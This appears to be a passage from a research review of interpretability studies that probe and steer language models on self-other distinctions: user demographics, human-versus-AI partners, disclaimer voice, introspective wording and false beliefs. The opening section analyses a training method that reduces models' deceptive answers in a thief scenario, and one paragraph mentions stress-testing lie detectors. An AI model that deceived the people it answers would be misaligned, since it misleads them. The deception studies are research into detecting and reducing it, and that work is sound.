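The published measurements suggest that the distance doesn't control deception. Gemma's average MLP distance didn't change while its deceptive answers fell by 91 points. Its distance over the attention layers did fall, from 11 to 7.67, but those include the layer that the loss acted on. In Mistral, training on outputs reduced the MLP distance by 56 percent and training on activations reduced it by 27 percent, yet the two resulting models had similar rates of deception.

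The "Perspectives" test is the most direct evidence that the distinction survived. The model has to keep Bob's belief apart from its own, and all three models still did so almost without error. Carauleanu and colleagues present this as a strength, because an assistant that confused its own beliefs with its user's would be useless. But it also means that the change is narrower than the name "overlap" implies.

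A simpler explanation for the fall in deception is that the model may have learned to name the room with the expensive object whoever asks. A thief choosing a room for itself would pick that one, and if the model gives Bob the same answer, that answer counts as honest. The treasure-hunt results are evidence against a rule tied to the original wording, but not against a general preference for naming the valuable location. A scenario in which Bob wants the cheap object, and honesty means naming its room, would help to separate the two explanations.

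### The chat template and the disclaimer voice

In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) studied how models talk about themselves. Every prompt in the main comparison invites self-reference, so the comparison is between different claims about the same subject. The model either denies having feelings or an inner life ("I'm just an AI"), which is the disclaimer voice, or asserts them ("I feel"), which is the experiential voice.

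Maczan compared eight pairs of base and chat models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The chat models answered with and without their template. Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all 9,600 outputs, and its disclaimer labels agreed perfectly with a human's on 87 samples. These are the averages on self-reference prompts:

| Condition | Disclaimer voice | Experiential voice | Amount of self-reference (0 to 2) |
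|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12% | 5.5% | 0.72 |
| Chat model, no template | 36% | 15% | 1.27 |
| Chat model, template | 53% | 1% | 1.90 |

Removing the template lowers both disclaimers and self-reference by about a third, so disclaimers may be rarer partly because self-reference is rarer. The drop in self-reference can't explain the rise in the experiential voice, which occurred in all eight models. The speaker may also have changed, because without a template nothing marks the output as the assistant's reply, and "I" could be a narrator the model invents. One of Gemma's outputs in this condition describes "a ceaseless river of data" and adds, "They call me AI."

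For three of the models, Maczan took the average middle-layer activation when the model was disclaiming and subtracted the average when it wasn't. He then multiplied this direction by 2 or −2 and added it to the activations at every generated token. The table gives the resulting disclaimer rates.

| Model | Template, unsteered | Template, added | Template, subtracted | No template, unsteered | No template, added |
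|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

Adding the direction without a template raised each model's rate to at least its level with a template. A random direction of the same length had little effect in Llama and Gemma but lowered Qwen's rate by 25 points. Subtracting the real direction lowered Qwen's rate by only 10 points, so that drop is not evidence of an effect specific to the direction. The 30-point increase from adding the direction is more convincing because the random direction lowered the rate. The usable range of strengths is narrow, since 15 percent of outputs were broken when the strength was 3 instead of 2.

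Linear probes on middle-layer activations detected disclaiming passages with an average AUROC of 0.82 and experiential ones with 0.81. Maczan reports no text-only baseline for these probes, and disclaimers use such recognisable wording that a text-only classifier might do as well or better.

The direction separates disclaiming from not disclaiming, but the experiment doesn't show that it is specific to statements about the model itself. It might also make models more likely to write sentences such as "Siri is just a program and has no feelings". Steering models along this direction while they describe another AI system would show whether it does.

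### The same word in self-examination and in ordinary description

*When Models Examine Themselves* (Dadfar, 2026) compares text about the model's processing with text about other things that uses the same word. Llama-3.1-8B wrote ten texts reporting "glints" in its own processing and ten about light glinting off a lake. Dadfar took the last layer's activations wherever "glint" occurred and subtracted the lake average from the self-examination average. The activations' mean cosine similarity was 0.96 or 0.97 within each group and 0.53 between groups.

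This design avoids the changed-pronoun problem but lets nearly everything else vary. Attention brings information from the surrounding text into the vector for "glint", so the direction could represent computing versus scenery, or abstract versus visual language.

The direction separated 20 new introspective prompts from 20 others with a Cohen's d of 4.27. Cohen's d is the difference between two means divided by their common standard deviation. For normal distributions with equal spread, it corresponds to an AUROC of Φ(d/√2), or about 0.999 here, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. But the other prompts were about topics such as freezing water, and the only one whose score overlapped with the introspective group was about CPU architecture. Dadfar attributes its high score to frequent use of the word "processing", which suggests that the direction partly tracks technical vocabulary.

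For the steering test, models wrote as many as 1,000 numbered observations of what happens when they process the question "What are you?" In 200 runs of Llama-3.1-70B, adding the direction at layer 5 of 80 increased the density of introspective words such as "flicker" and "pulse" (d = 0.59). Under the same formula, a steered run has the higher density in about 66 percent of random pairs. Telling the model that it was only matching patterns lowered the density, with an effect about twice as large. Dadfar describes extracting the direction at the last layer but steers near the start of the network, so the steering doesn't show that early layers represent the distinction in the same way. Ferrara avoided this problem by rebuilding the pain direction at each layer.

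Dadfar's main claim is that the words a model uses when examining itself track its activations. In 50 unsteered runs, Llama-3.1-70B used "loop" and related words more often when the size of its activations was more similar from one token to the next (r = 0.44). In 25 descriptive texts about roller coasters, knitting and other looping things, the correlation was only 0.05, although these words appeared nine times as often. Use of "surge" correlated with peak activation size in self-examination (r = 0.44), but it failed the same control because the correlation was even stronger in descriptions of waves and power surges (r = 0.60).

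A correlation in one group and none in the other doesn't establish that the groups differ. Fisher's test for two independent correlations, applied to the published figures, gives p ≈ 0.10 for "loop". The ordinary word "pull", which the prompt uses for each numbered observation, correlated with the same activation measure at 0.40. The results for Qwen2.5-32B are stronger. "Mirror" correlated with slow swings in activation size at 0.62 in self-examination and −0.09 in descriptions, and "expand" at 0.58 and −0.14. The same test gives p ≈ 0.002 for each word. Dadfar did not extract a direction from Qwen or steer it.

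Format could still explain the result even for Qwen, because the self-examinations are long numbered lists and the descriptions are ordinary prose, which could change how activation size varies along the text. Dadfar asked a closed model for 1,500 numbered observations of a forest at dawn, to check that the format alone didn't produce introspective words. Running the same task on Llama and Qwen and recording their activations would control for the format. Asking for numbered observations of another AI system's processing would also keep the technical vocabulary and change only the subject.

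## Probes for who the user is, and whether the partner is human

Users rarely state their age or income, but their wording often gives clues. Researchers have trained probes to test whether a model uses these clues to represent its user, and whether it represents a conversation partner as a human or as another AI system. Both kinds of probe test who holds the trait, because it has to belong to the user and not to the assistant or to someone the user mentions.

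### Role-played users

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues probed LLaMA-2-13B-Chat for its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Few real conversations include this information, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-Chat play users with a given attribute, generating between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations per attribute.

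They trained two kinds of linear probe. A reading probe uses the activations after an added prompt about the user, such as "I think the age of this user is". A control probe uses the activations at the end of the user's message. "Control" here refers to steering the model, not to control tasks.

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) later trained a text-only baseline on the same conversations. The baseline counts short sequences of words and letters and uses no language model.

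| Attribute | Most common class | Reading probe | Control probe | Text-only baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (4 classes) | 25% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| Gender (2) | 50% | 94% | 91% | 92% |
| Education (3) | 33% | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| Socioeconomic status (3) | 33% | 97% | 95% | 96% |

All four reading probes score within the baseline's margin of error, and all four control probes score below the baseline. The baseline does about as well when it is given only the user's messages, so the clues are in what the role-played users write.

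Garg proposes to report how much of the gap between a simple baseline and the best possible score a probe closes:

U = (probe − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline).

For gender, with a ceiling of 1, the rounded figures give U = (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.25. A two-point drop in the probe's accuracy would lower U to 0, and a two-point rise would raise it to 0.5. U is almost uninformative here because the baseline is so close to the ceiling, and Garg relies on the plain comparison.

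The role-players wrote their messages to display the attribute, and the baseline, a simple text classifier, matches the probe. Some text classifier could always do so, because the language model also has only the text to go by, so a match doesn't rule out a representation of the user. But a match by such a simple classifier weakens the probe's accuracy as evidence for one. Garg concludes that the accuracies can neither establish nor rule out a model of the user.

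Another weakness is that the labels record the attribute the role-player was told to display, which may differ from what the model infers. If the model mistakes a female user for a man, a probe that correctly decodes the model's estimate is marked wrong. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) instead starts from the model's answers to multiple-choice questions about 13 user attributes, including gender, political orientation and intent.

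Steering provides evidence that doesn't depend on probe accuracy. In a 2025 follow-up, *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues moved the activations of several open models along the probes' weight vectors and compared the models' responses to 120 requests. The edits had the same effects on the responses as stating the attribute in the prompt. As they increased the user's represented socioeconomic status, the price of the items a model suggested rose step by step. The directions therefore affect behaviour, although a direction that represents anyone's wealth, not just the user's, might also lead a model to suggest expensive items.

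### Real people

In the same work, Chen and colleagues tested their probes on Reddit comments by people who had reported their own gender. The probes were 89.5 percent accurate, although they had been trained only on role-played conversations. This is better evidence than the scores in the table, because nobody had asked the commenters to display their gender.

Garg's baseline generalized less well to a smaller change. After training on GPT-3.5's conversations, it identified gender with 95 percent accuracy in new GPT-3.5 conversations but 76 percent in LLaMA-2-Chat's. It had evidently learned GPT-3.5's style as well as signs of gender. The probes may have learned something more general, but the two tests use different texts. Chen and colleagues also report no text-only baseline for Reddit, where a comment can reveal the writer's gender by mentioning a beard or pregnancy. They call their analysis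 "delicate" because of confounding variables.

Real conversations with chatbots give much weaker results. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) trained new probes on the last token's activations in Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used two collections of conversations whose participants had reported their own demographics. PRISM has 8,011 conversations by 1,500 people from 75 countries, and the Community Alignment Dataset has 26,521 English conversations by people in India and the United States.

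The measure of success was macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each group. A group's F1 combines the share of the probe's guesses for that group that are correct with the share of the group's members that the probe finds. Small groups count as much as large ones, so a probe that ignores them scores badly. On a scale of 0 to 100, the best probes reached about 70 with two groups of equal size and about 40 with all groups. In most cases, the probes did slightly better than guessing in some later layers. English proficiency was the easiest attribute to decode.

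These probes had the advantage of being trained and tested on the same kind of conversation. But the conversations very rarely mention the user's demographics, and three quarters of those in the Community Alignment Dataset open with a message that the researchers supplied. Such messages may reveal much less about a person than Reddit comments do.

A probe for a user's age may also partly detect topic, since younger participants in PRISM talk more about looking for jobs. To compare how topic and the user's group affect Gemma's behaviour, Neplenbroek and colleagues added the same salary questions to different conversations and recorded the figures Gemma recommended. The table shows the average difference between two users.

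| | Same demographic group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic adds $173 to $194 to the difference, while changing the group adds at most $25. So a model can give two groups slightly different advice because they discuss different topics, even if it doesn't represent which group a user belongs to.

### Names and occupations

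Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, trained probes on prompts in which users state their demographic attributes, then applied them to prompts that only hint at these attributes. In the 2,500 training prompts, users state their gender (male or female), race (Black or White) and class (rich or poor). They also mention someone with a different attribute, as in "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich". A quarter of the prompts were translated into ten other languages. The probes used the activations of the last token. At the best layer of each model, the average AUROC across the three attributes was 0.995 for Magistral 24B, 0.999 for Qwen3 14B, 0.990 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.921 for the much smaller OLMo2-1B.

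The next test used messages in which the user gives only a name or a job. The names were among the most common in United States census records for men or women, or for Black or White people. In Magistral, the gender probe separated male from female first names with an AUROC of 0.989, and the race probe separated Black from White last names with an AUROC of 0.984. Across 50 occupations, the gender scores from the three larger models had rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.87 with the actual share of women in each occupation. The class score correlated less closely with hourly wages, at 0.40 to 0.70.

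The probes learned from explicit statements, so the associations with names and jobs must come from the models. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for the origin of these associations in OLMo's training text, which is public. The more often women held an occupation in a sample of that text, the more strongly OLMo's activations indicated a female user when the user mentioned having that job (r = 0.80).

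A name has less influence when it is only a signature. *It's How You Ask* (2026) reports that probes identified the gender of a sign-off name with at most 71.7 percent accuracy, and that these names did not affect the models' output. Wording associated with men or women was far easier to decode and did affect the output. The method may explain the difference from Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's results. These probes used activations averaged over the whole prompt, of which a signature is a small part, while Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used only the last token of short messages about the name.

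### Bound to the user, or only present in the conversation

A high score for "I work as a nurse" could mean that the model represents its user as a woman, or that the word "nurse" activates a representation of women, whoever the nurse is. All of the name and occupation prompts are in the first person, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right. "My neighbor works as a nurse" might get the same score.

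A forum post, *What gives you away*, has evidence that probes like Chen and colleagues' respond partly to words about other people. Its author changed one feature at a time in 48 neutral messages to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which produced 520 pairs, and recorded how far the probes' scores moved. In a separate check on gendered phrases, the gender probe gave these probabilities that the user is male:

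| Message | Probability of "male" |
|---|---|
| Neutral message | 0.94 |
| "As a dad of three" | 0.996 |
| "As a mum of three" | about 0.5 |
| "My husband and I" | 0.97 |
| "My wife and I" | 0.95 |

The phrase "my husband and I" scores as more male than either "my wife and I" or a neutral message, although most people who write it are women. Mentioning a brother or sister also shifted the estimate of the user's gender towards the sibling's. The effect depends on phrasing, since "I have a husband" scores as female.

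A simple formula makes the difference between the two readings precise. Let u be +1 if the user is male and −1 if the user is female, let t be the same for the other person, and let k be the score of a neutral message. Suppose the probe's raw score is

s = k + a × u + b × t.

b is zero if the trait is bound to the user, and equals a if the probe only detects gendered content. The raw scores for "dad" and "mum" are 5.5 and 0, so a is 2.75. In "my husband and I", the user is probably a woman, so u is −1 and t is +1, while "my wife and I" reverses both signs. The first phrase should score 2 × (b − a) higher than the second. The actual difference is 0.56, so b is about 3.03, slightly more than a. By this estimate, the probe responds to the spouse's gender about as strongly as to the user's, as it would if it only detected gendered content. The estimate is rough, because "dad" and "husband" may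 differ in strength and "my husband" only implies the user's gender. The formula also can't explain why "I have a husband" scores as female. Comparing "As a dad" with "My dad" would be a cleaner test.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, by contrast, have evidence that the model binds the trait to the user. Their training prompts penalise a probe that responds equally to the user's wealth and a neighbour's. They also report that the probes still performed well on prompts meant to confuse the two, such as "I'm poor, but my rich neighbor thinks I'm wealthy". This doesn't contradict the forum post, whose probes were trained on conversations where separating the user from others would have improved accuracy little. A model could bind a trait to the user along one direction and respond to gendered words in general along another.

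Even so, the user's trait comes before the other person's in every example that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti print. A probe could do well on such prompts if the model represented whichever trait came first more strongly. A stricter test would use sentences with the same words and vary the order as well:

- "I'm a nurse and my neighbor is a plumber."
- "I'm a plumber and my neighbor is a nurse."
- "My neighbor is a plumber and I'm a nurse."
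- "My neighbor is a nurse and I'm a plumber."

A probe that detects only which words are present gives all four sentences the same score, and so does a text-only baseline that counts single words. A probe that follows order gives the first and last sentences the same score. Only a probe for the user's own trait groups the first with the third and the second with the fourth.

Steering could also test binding. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti moved the activations along each probe's direction and asked the model to guess facts about the user. The race direction changed its guess about where the user's parents were from (Nigeria or France), the gender direction changed the user's first name (Luna or Max), and the class direction changed where the user lived (the South Bronx or Manhattan). They did not ask for the neighbour's first name or address. If steering changed those answers too, the directions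 would represent gender or wealth in general rather than the user's in particular.

Another possible test is to change the user partway through a conversation, as the forum post *do llms change their minds about their users and know it* does with the user's age. This shows how quickly an estimate adapts, but it can't establish binding, because the topic and wording change along with the user.

### A partner labelled as a human or an AI

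All of these studies assume that the user is human. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "interlocutor awareness" for a model's ability to identify its conversation partner and adapt to it. In *Attributions of Mind to Humans and AI*, a set of slides on unpublished work, Metzgar, a doctoral student at Princeton, looked for a sign of this ability in a model's activations.

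Metzgar had two copies of LLaMA-2-13B-Chat talk to each other. The copy under study, called the participant, received a prompt that named its partner, such as "Gregory (a human)" or "ChatGPT (an AI)". The partner was actually LLaMA-2-13B-Chat in both cases. Fifty participants discussed 40 topics each, producing 2,000 five-turn conversations. The design copies an experiment in which 23 people talked to partners with these labels while in a brain scanner.

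For the participant model, the partner is in the user's position, whether it is labeled human or AI. The experiment therefore tests whether the model represents what kind of agent its user is, not whether it distinguishes its user from another agent in the same conversation.

The label changed the participant's behaviour on 17 of 23 measures. The participant asked more questions, used more fillers and wrote more about mental states when its partner was labelled "human", and was more polite and positive when its partner was labelled "AI".

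No published paper seems to report the probes. The closest is *Comparing LLM and Human Responses to Human- and AI-labeled Partners*, which reports how GPT-3.5-turbo behaved in the same experimental design. Like LLaMA-2, GPT-3.5-turbo asked "human" partners more questions, but it was also more polite to them, whereas LLaMA-2 was more polite to "AI" partners. The label's effect on style therefore depends partly on the model.

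Metzgar's probes use the activations at the token where the participant is about to reply. Metzgar trained a separate logistic regression at each of 41 depths to predict the label, using 80 percent of the conversations for training and the rest for testing. The best probe scored 79.5 percent, and the average over all depths was 73.6 percent.

In the control, the participant's prompt presented the same words as a code word, with "Your code word for this session is" followed by "a human" or "an AI". The best of the 41 probes reached only 55.0 percent accuracy, and the average was 51.7 percent. With 400 test conversations, the standard error of guessing is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400), or 2.5 points. The best probe was therefore two standard errors above chance, which is unremarkable for the highest of 41 results.

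### What the code word rules out

The control shows that the probe is not simply detecting traces of the words "a human" and "an AI" left over from the prompt. The participant has these words in its context in both versions, but a probe can recover them at the reply only when they describe the partner.

But the two versions also differ in their use of names. In the partner version, Gregory and Rebecca are always human and ChatGPT and GPT-4 are always AI systems, while the code-word prompt contains no names. Since the data are split by conversation, the same names presumably occur in both the training and the test data, and a probe could learn to separate the two pairs of names. Pairing each name with both labels, as in "Gregory (an AI)", would show whether the probe follows the name or the label.

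The style of the conversation is a more serious confound. By the time Metzgar takes the activations, the participant may have written several turns, which differ by label in their questions, fillers, politeness and formality. The partner's replies will have adapted to these differences. The probe could therefore identify the label from the text without any representation of the partner. The control can't exclude this, because the code word changed none of the 23 measures of behaviour, so there was no difference in style for the probe to detect.

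The probes do seem to pick up differences in the text, since they beat chance at all 41 depths. These apparently include the token embeddings, where a vector in LLaMA-2 depends only on the token itself. If every conversation had the same template token at this position, the embeddings would be identical and no probe could beat chance there. The token must therefore vary with the label, probably because the conversations had already diverged. However, the token's identity can explain only a small part of the peak, because the probes at the first five depths are not significantly better than those for the code word.

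To separate the effect of the partner's label from that of the conversation's style, one could take a finished conversation, change only the label in the prompt, and run the probe again. Li and colleagues use fixed texts in a similar way for role labels. If the probe's prediction changes with the label, the model is using the label; otherwise, the probe is relying on the conversation. One could also delete the label and measure how much accuracy remains, or train a text-only baseline on the conversations without the prompt.

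### Steering towards a human or an AI partner

Metzgar also steered the model at the 15 depths with the most accurate probes, adding each probe's weight vector for "human" and subtracting it for "AI". The model answered 60 questions under each condition. Steering towards "human" and towards "AI" produced significantly different answers on 13 of 21 measures. On 11 of these, the difference went in the same direction as in the unsteered conversations. The other two, quantifiers and verbs such as "believe", had shown no effect of the label in those conversations.

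The unsteered model gives a numbered list of tips when asked how to politely ask a neighbour to be quiet. Steering towards "AI" barely changes this answer, while steering towards "human" makes it chatty and adds stage directions such as "*giggle*" and "*blush*".

These results show that the probes' directions can change the model's output, but they would be equally likely if the probes had instead learned to distinguish chatty conversations from formal ones, since adding such a probe's weight vector would make the answers chattier. Metzgar also chose the steering strength partly by how many measures it changed, and none of the three conditions steers along a random direction. It would be more informative to ask the steered model questions whose answers depend on the partner's nature, such as whether its partner needs to sleep or has a body. A direction for casual style should hardly affect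 those answers.

The slides contain some evidence against a pure style explanation. Metzgar wrote matched prompts about humans and AI systems for ten mental topics, such as emotion, attention and agency, and computed a direction for each topic from the difference in activations. The probes' weight vectors aligned more closely with all ten than with directions for two controls, biological processes and round and angular shapes. For formality, expertise and helpfulness, the alignment did not differ significantly from that for at least one of the controls.

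The probes align more closely with mental topics than with biological ones, which suggests that they capture something about minds as well as conversational manner. But the closer alignment could also come from the contrast between emotional and technical language in the prompts. In one pair, a human takes "a deep breath" to calm down, while an AI executes "a scheduled cooldown routine". The words "human" and "AI" alone can't explain the closer alignment, because the biological prompts contrast humans and AI systems too.

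## What a character believes and what the model knows

Two agents can hold conflicting beliefs about the same object, so a model that mixes up who believes what will give wrong answers. Psychologists test whether children can keep such beliefs separate with the false-belief task, in which a character misses a change that the audience sees. In one such story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk without her seeing. Noor still believes the pitcher contains oat milk, but someone who tracks only the true contents will say she believes it contains almond milk. In a control version, Noor sees the swap, so her belief is true.

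Probes on such stories test whether activations encode who holds a belief. One narrator tells the whole story and the belief is about a pitcher, so neither the source of the sentences nor the subject of the belief distinguishes Noor from anyone else.

### Two labels for one statement

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used stories of this kind from the BigToM dataset to probe Mistral-7B-Instruct. They followed each story with a statement about the changed object and gave the pair two labels, one for whether the statement is true according to the character and one for whether it is true according to an "oracle", a spectator who knows everything in the story.

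| Story | Statement: the pitcher contains... | Noor's label | Oracle's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | almond milk | True | True |
| Noor sees the swap | oat milk | False | False |
| Noor misses the swap | almond milk | False | True |
| Noor misses the swap | oat milk | True | False |

Each probe is a logistic regression trained on the output of one attention head at the last token. Some probes predict one agent's label, and others predict which of the four combinations of labels applies. The table gives the accuracy of the best head for each task, averaged over 100 random splits of the data.

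| Probe for | Layer | Chance | Accuracy | When the character sees the change | When the character misses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle's label | 14 | 50% | 97.8% | 97.7% | 97.8% |
| Character's label | 10 | 50% | 78.3% | 80.7% | 76.2% |
| Both at once | 12 | 25% | 79.0% | 84.0% | 75.3% |

Probes on many attention heads predict the oracle's label well, but on most heads they do no better than chance at predicting the character's label. The paper's main text reports an accuracy of over 80 percent for the best heads on the character's label, which is slightly higher than the average over the 100 splits.

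### A belief, or two separate facts

The character's label is hard to predict from a statement's wording alone, because every statement is true for Noor in one story and false in the other. Let s be +1 if Noor sees the swap and −1 if she misses it, and let r be +1 if the statement is true in reality and −1 if it is false. The statement is true for Noor exactly when s × r is +1.

Suppose a head represents only s and r, along separate directions. A linear probe then computes a × s + b × r + c. Its scores are a + b + c and −a − b + c for the two cases that are true for Noor, and a − b + c and −a + b + c for the two that are false. Each pair adds up to 2c, so the probe can't make both scores in the first pair positive and both in the second negative. It therefore gets at most three of the four cases right, or 75 percent.

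The best head's 78.3 percent is just above this limit, which suggests that the head carries some information about the combination, and so about the belief itself. Zhu and colleagues also found that their ten best heads all did significantly better than a 75 percent baseline. But the margin is small, and the 100 splits reuse the same stories, so the result is less certain than the p-values imply.

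The four-way probe doesn't have this limit, because each of its four classes corresponds to one combination of s and r. It could be perfectly accurate even if the head represented only whether the statement is true and whether Noor saw the swap, so its accuracy doesn't show that the model has computed what Noor believes.

The oracle's label has a different weakness. In several of the stories that Zhu and colleagues print, the change makes things worse: a monkey eats the ripe mangoes, sediment damages a coral formation, or a cat crushes the tomatoes. In these stories, the statement that reports the damage is always the true one. If many BigToM stories follow this pattern, a probe could predict the oracle's label from the tone of the statement without using the story. A text-only baseline given just the statements would measure how much this clue contributes.

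### Steering, and transfer to other questions

Zhu and colleagues then asked Mistral and a second model, DeepSeek-7B-Chat, what the character believes, while adding a probe's direction to the outputs of selected heads. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Both" is the share of scenarios in which the model answers correctly whether or not the character sees the change.

| Direction added | Mistral: sees | Mistral: misses | Mistral: both | DeepSeek: sees | DeepSeek: misses | DeepSeek: both |
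|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| True for the character | 96 | 30 | 29 | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| False for the oracle | 84 | 49 | 41 | 65 | 46 | 44 |
| True for the character and false for the oracle | 85 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 38 |

The direction for the character's belief has almost no effect on Mistral, but the direction from the four-way probe doubles its accuracy on false beliefs. Zhu and colleagues conclude that these representations play a pivotal role in the model's social reasoning. However, a statement can be true for the character and false for the oracle only if the character missed the change. The four-way probe's direction might therefore encode only that the character missed something, which would improve accuracy when the character did and reduce it otherwise.

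DeepSeek's results fit this explanation. Its score rises by 27 points when the character misses the change and falls by 10 when she sees it, and its score on "both" is lower than with steering in a random direction. Mistral's score on "both" rises by 27 points, so steering Mistral must do more than replace one kind of error with another. Zhu and colleagues attribute part of the loss on true beliefs to answers in an invalid format.

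To test transfer, they applied the same four-way direction to questions about what the character will do next and questions about what belief explains an action the character has taken. When the character had missed the change, Mistral's accuracy rose from 30 to 40 percent on actions and from 22 to 38 percent on beliefs inferred from actions. When the character had seen it, accuracy on the inferred beliefs fell from 91 to 73 percent. On ToMi, a dataset whose stories are constructed differently, the direction raised Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions from 63.8 to 71.0 percent but its overall accuracy by only 1.9 points. Scores on general knowledge hardly changed. The direction therefore has some effect beyond the questions it came from, again mostly on false beliefs.

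### Attention heads, and a "self" inside the story

The probes read the outputs of individual attention heads, not the residual stream, to which the model adds those outputs. A probe on one head shows that the information passes through that head, but a linear probe might not be able to read it from the residual stream.

The "self" in the title refers to the oracle, whose belief is only what follows from the text. Zhu and colleagues treat the oracle's label as the model's own belief because the model has read the whole story, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise takes the results as evidence of a distinction between self and other. But the comparison is between a character's belief and the facts of the story, and doesn't involve the assistant. A model can represent that the pitcher in the story contains almond milk without believing anything about a real pitcher,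 just as a reader of a detective novel can know who the murderer is without believing that anyone died.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as the answer that its ordinary helpful persona, the assistant, gives consistently when it has no incentive to lie. The paper checks for consistency by sampling five answers to each question. A false-belief experiment about the assistant would contrast its default belief with someone else's belief.

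### Twelve models and four changes to the prompt

In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) repeated the probing on the residual stream of 12 Pythia and Llama-2 models, again on BigToM stories and at the last token. Accuracy on the oracle's label approached 100 percent, and even the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, reached 95 percent. A model that small is unlikely to follow these stories well, which adds to the suspicion that the oracle's label can be inferred from the statements alone.

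Probes were less accurate on the character's label. They reached about 80 percent on Llama-2-13B but only about 60 percent on Pythia-12B, well below what a probe could in principle get from two separate facts. Fine-tuning helped the smaller models most, raising accuracy by up to 29 points in Llama-2-7B and 26 points in Pythia-6.9B.

As a control, Bortoletto and colleagues shuffled the character's labels, and the probes' accuracy fell to chance. This control can't rule out that the probes relied on superficial clues. Probes that used only the main directions of variation in the activations kept most of their accuracy.

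The researchers then changed the prompt in ways that leave the correct label alone:

| Change | Expected effect | Effect on accuracy for the character's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Ten random tokens before the statement | Lower | Generally lower |
| An extra statement from an unrelated story | Lower | Lower in all Llama-2 models |
| A note that the statement refers to the end of the story | Higher | Generally lower |
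| A sentence giving the character's initial belief | Higher | Higher |

The note about timing should have helped, because "the pitcher contains oat milk" is true at the start of the story and false at the end. Accuracy on the oracle's label stayed high throughout, at about 95 percent even with the unrelated statement. The contrast suggests that the models' representations of the character's beliefs are more fragile than their representations of the story's facts, although the oracle's label could also be less affected by such changes because it is easier to predict.

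Bortoletto and colleagues also steered the models along the average difference between activations for two opposing completions of a story. With steering, Llama-2-13B-chat increased the share of scenarios it answered correctly in both versions from 47 to 91 percent. Accuracy improved on true beliefs as well as false ones, so the direction doesn't only represent that the character missed something. They interpret it as taking another agent's perspective, but it could also represent giving the correct answer.

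### How the model binds a character to a belief

Probes can find a belief without revealing how the model constructs it. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced how the 80-layer Llama-3-70B-Instruct does this. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a different drink. The model must say what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that character couldn't have seen it being filled. The main stories therefore test whether the model can tell when a character knows something and when they don't, though the researchers report the same mechanism on the BigToM benchmark.

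According to Prakash and colleagues, the model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. It copies the marks for the character and the container to the position of the drink, which binds the three together. When a question names a character and a container, the model uses their marks to find the drink bound to them, then looks back at that drink's position to retrieve the word. They call each retrieval a lookback.

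Their evidence comes from copying activations between stories. Suppose the original story mentions beer and then coffee, and the correct answer is coffee. In another story, tea comes first and is the correct answer. The researchers replaced the vector at the original prompt's last token with the one from the other story. After layer 56, this changed the answer to "tea", so the vector represented the drink itself. Between layers 34 and 52, it changed the answer to "beer", which is correct in neither story but comes first in the original, so the vector there must mean something like "the first drink".

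If a sentence establishes that one character can see the other's actions, the model adds a further mark to that sentence, which lets it retrieve information about the observed character. This process does not require a permanent feature for "Noor's belief". The model can assemble the belief when a question depends on it, much as Zhang and McCoy's account of slots and contents would predict.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied explicitly stated beliefs, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They trained a small subspace at the position of the colour to control the model's answer about Anna's belief. In three models, the same subspace affected answers about reality 87 to 95 percent as strongly. It therefore stores a colour without marking whether that colour is believed or real. Another subspace,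 at the end of the question, determines whether the model reports the belief or the reality. Removing it from OLMo-2-7B reduced correct answers about the belief from 95.6 percent to zero.

A linear probe at the colour word in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct perfectly separated believed colours from real ones in layers 1 to 28. Attention can easily bring traces of "believes" or "in reality" to that position. But the subspace that controls the colour in the answer doesn't depend on whether that colour is believed or real.

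### The user's belief against the assistant's

A chat in which the user and the assistant disagree would test the distinction between self and other more directly than any of these stories. No published study seems to have trained probes for both parties' beliefs in such a chat.

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, comes nearest to testing whether a model represents the user's view separately from its own. Tran trained a linear probe to predict whether a model's first answer to a factual question was correct, then applied it unchanged after the user had replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score rose when the model switched to the correct answer, but also when it kept a wrong one. The score seems to track whether the model sticks to an answer, not whether the answer is true. This result held on new questions in Qwen2.5-7B, with some support from Llama-3-8B, but not in four other models. The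 probe has no label for what the user believes, so it can't show whether the model represents the two views separately.

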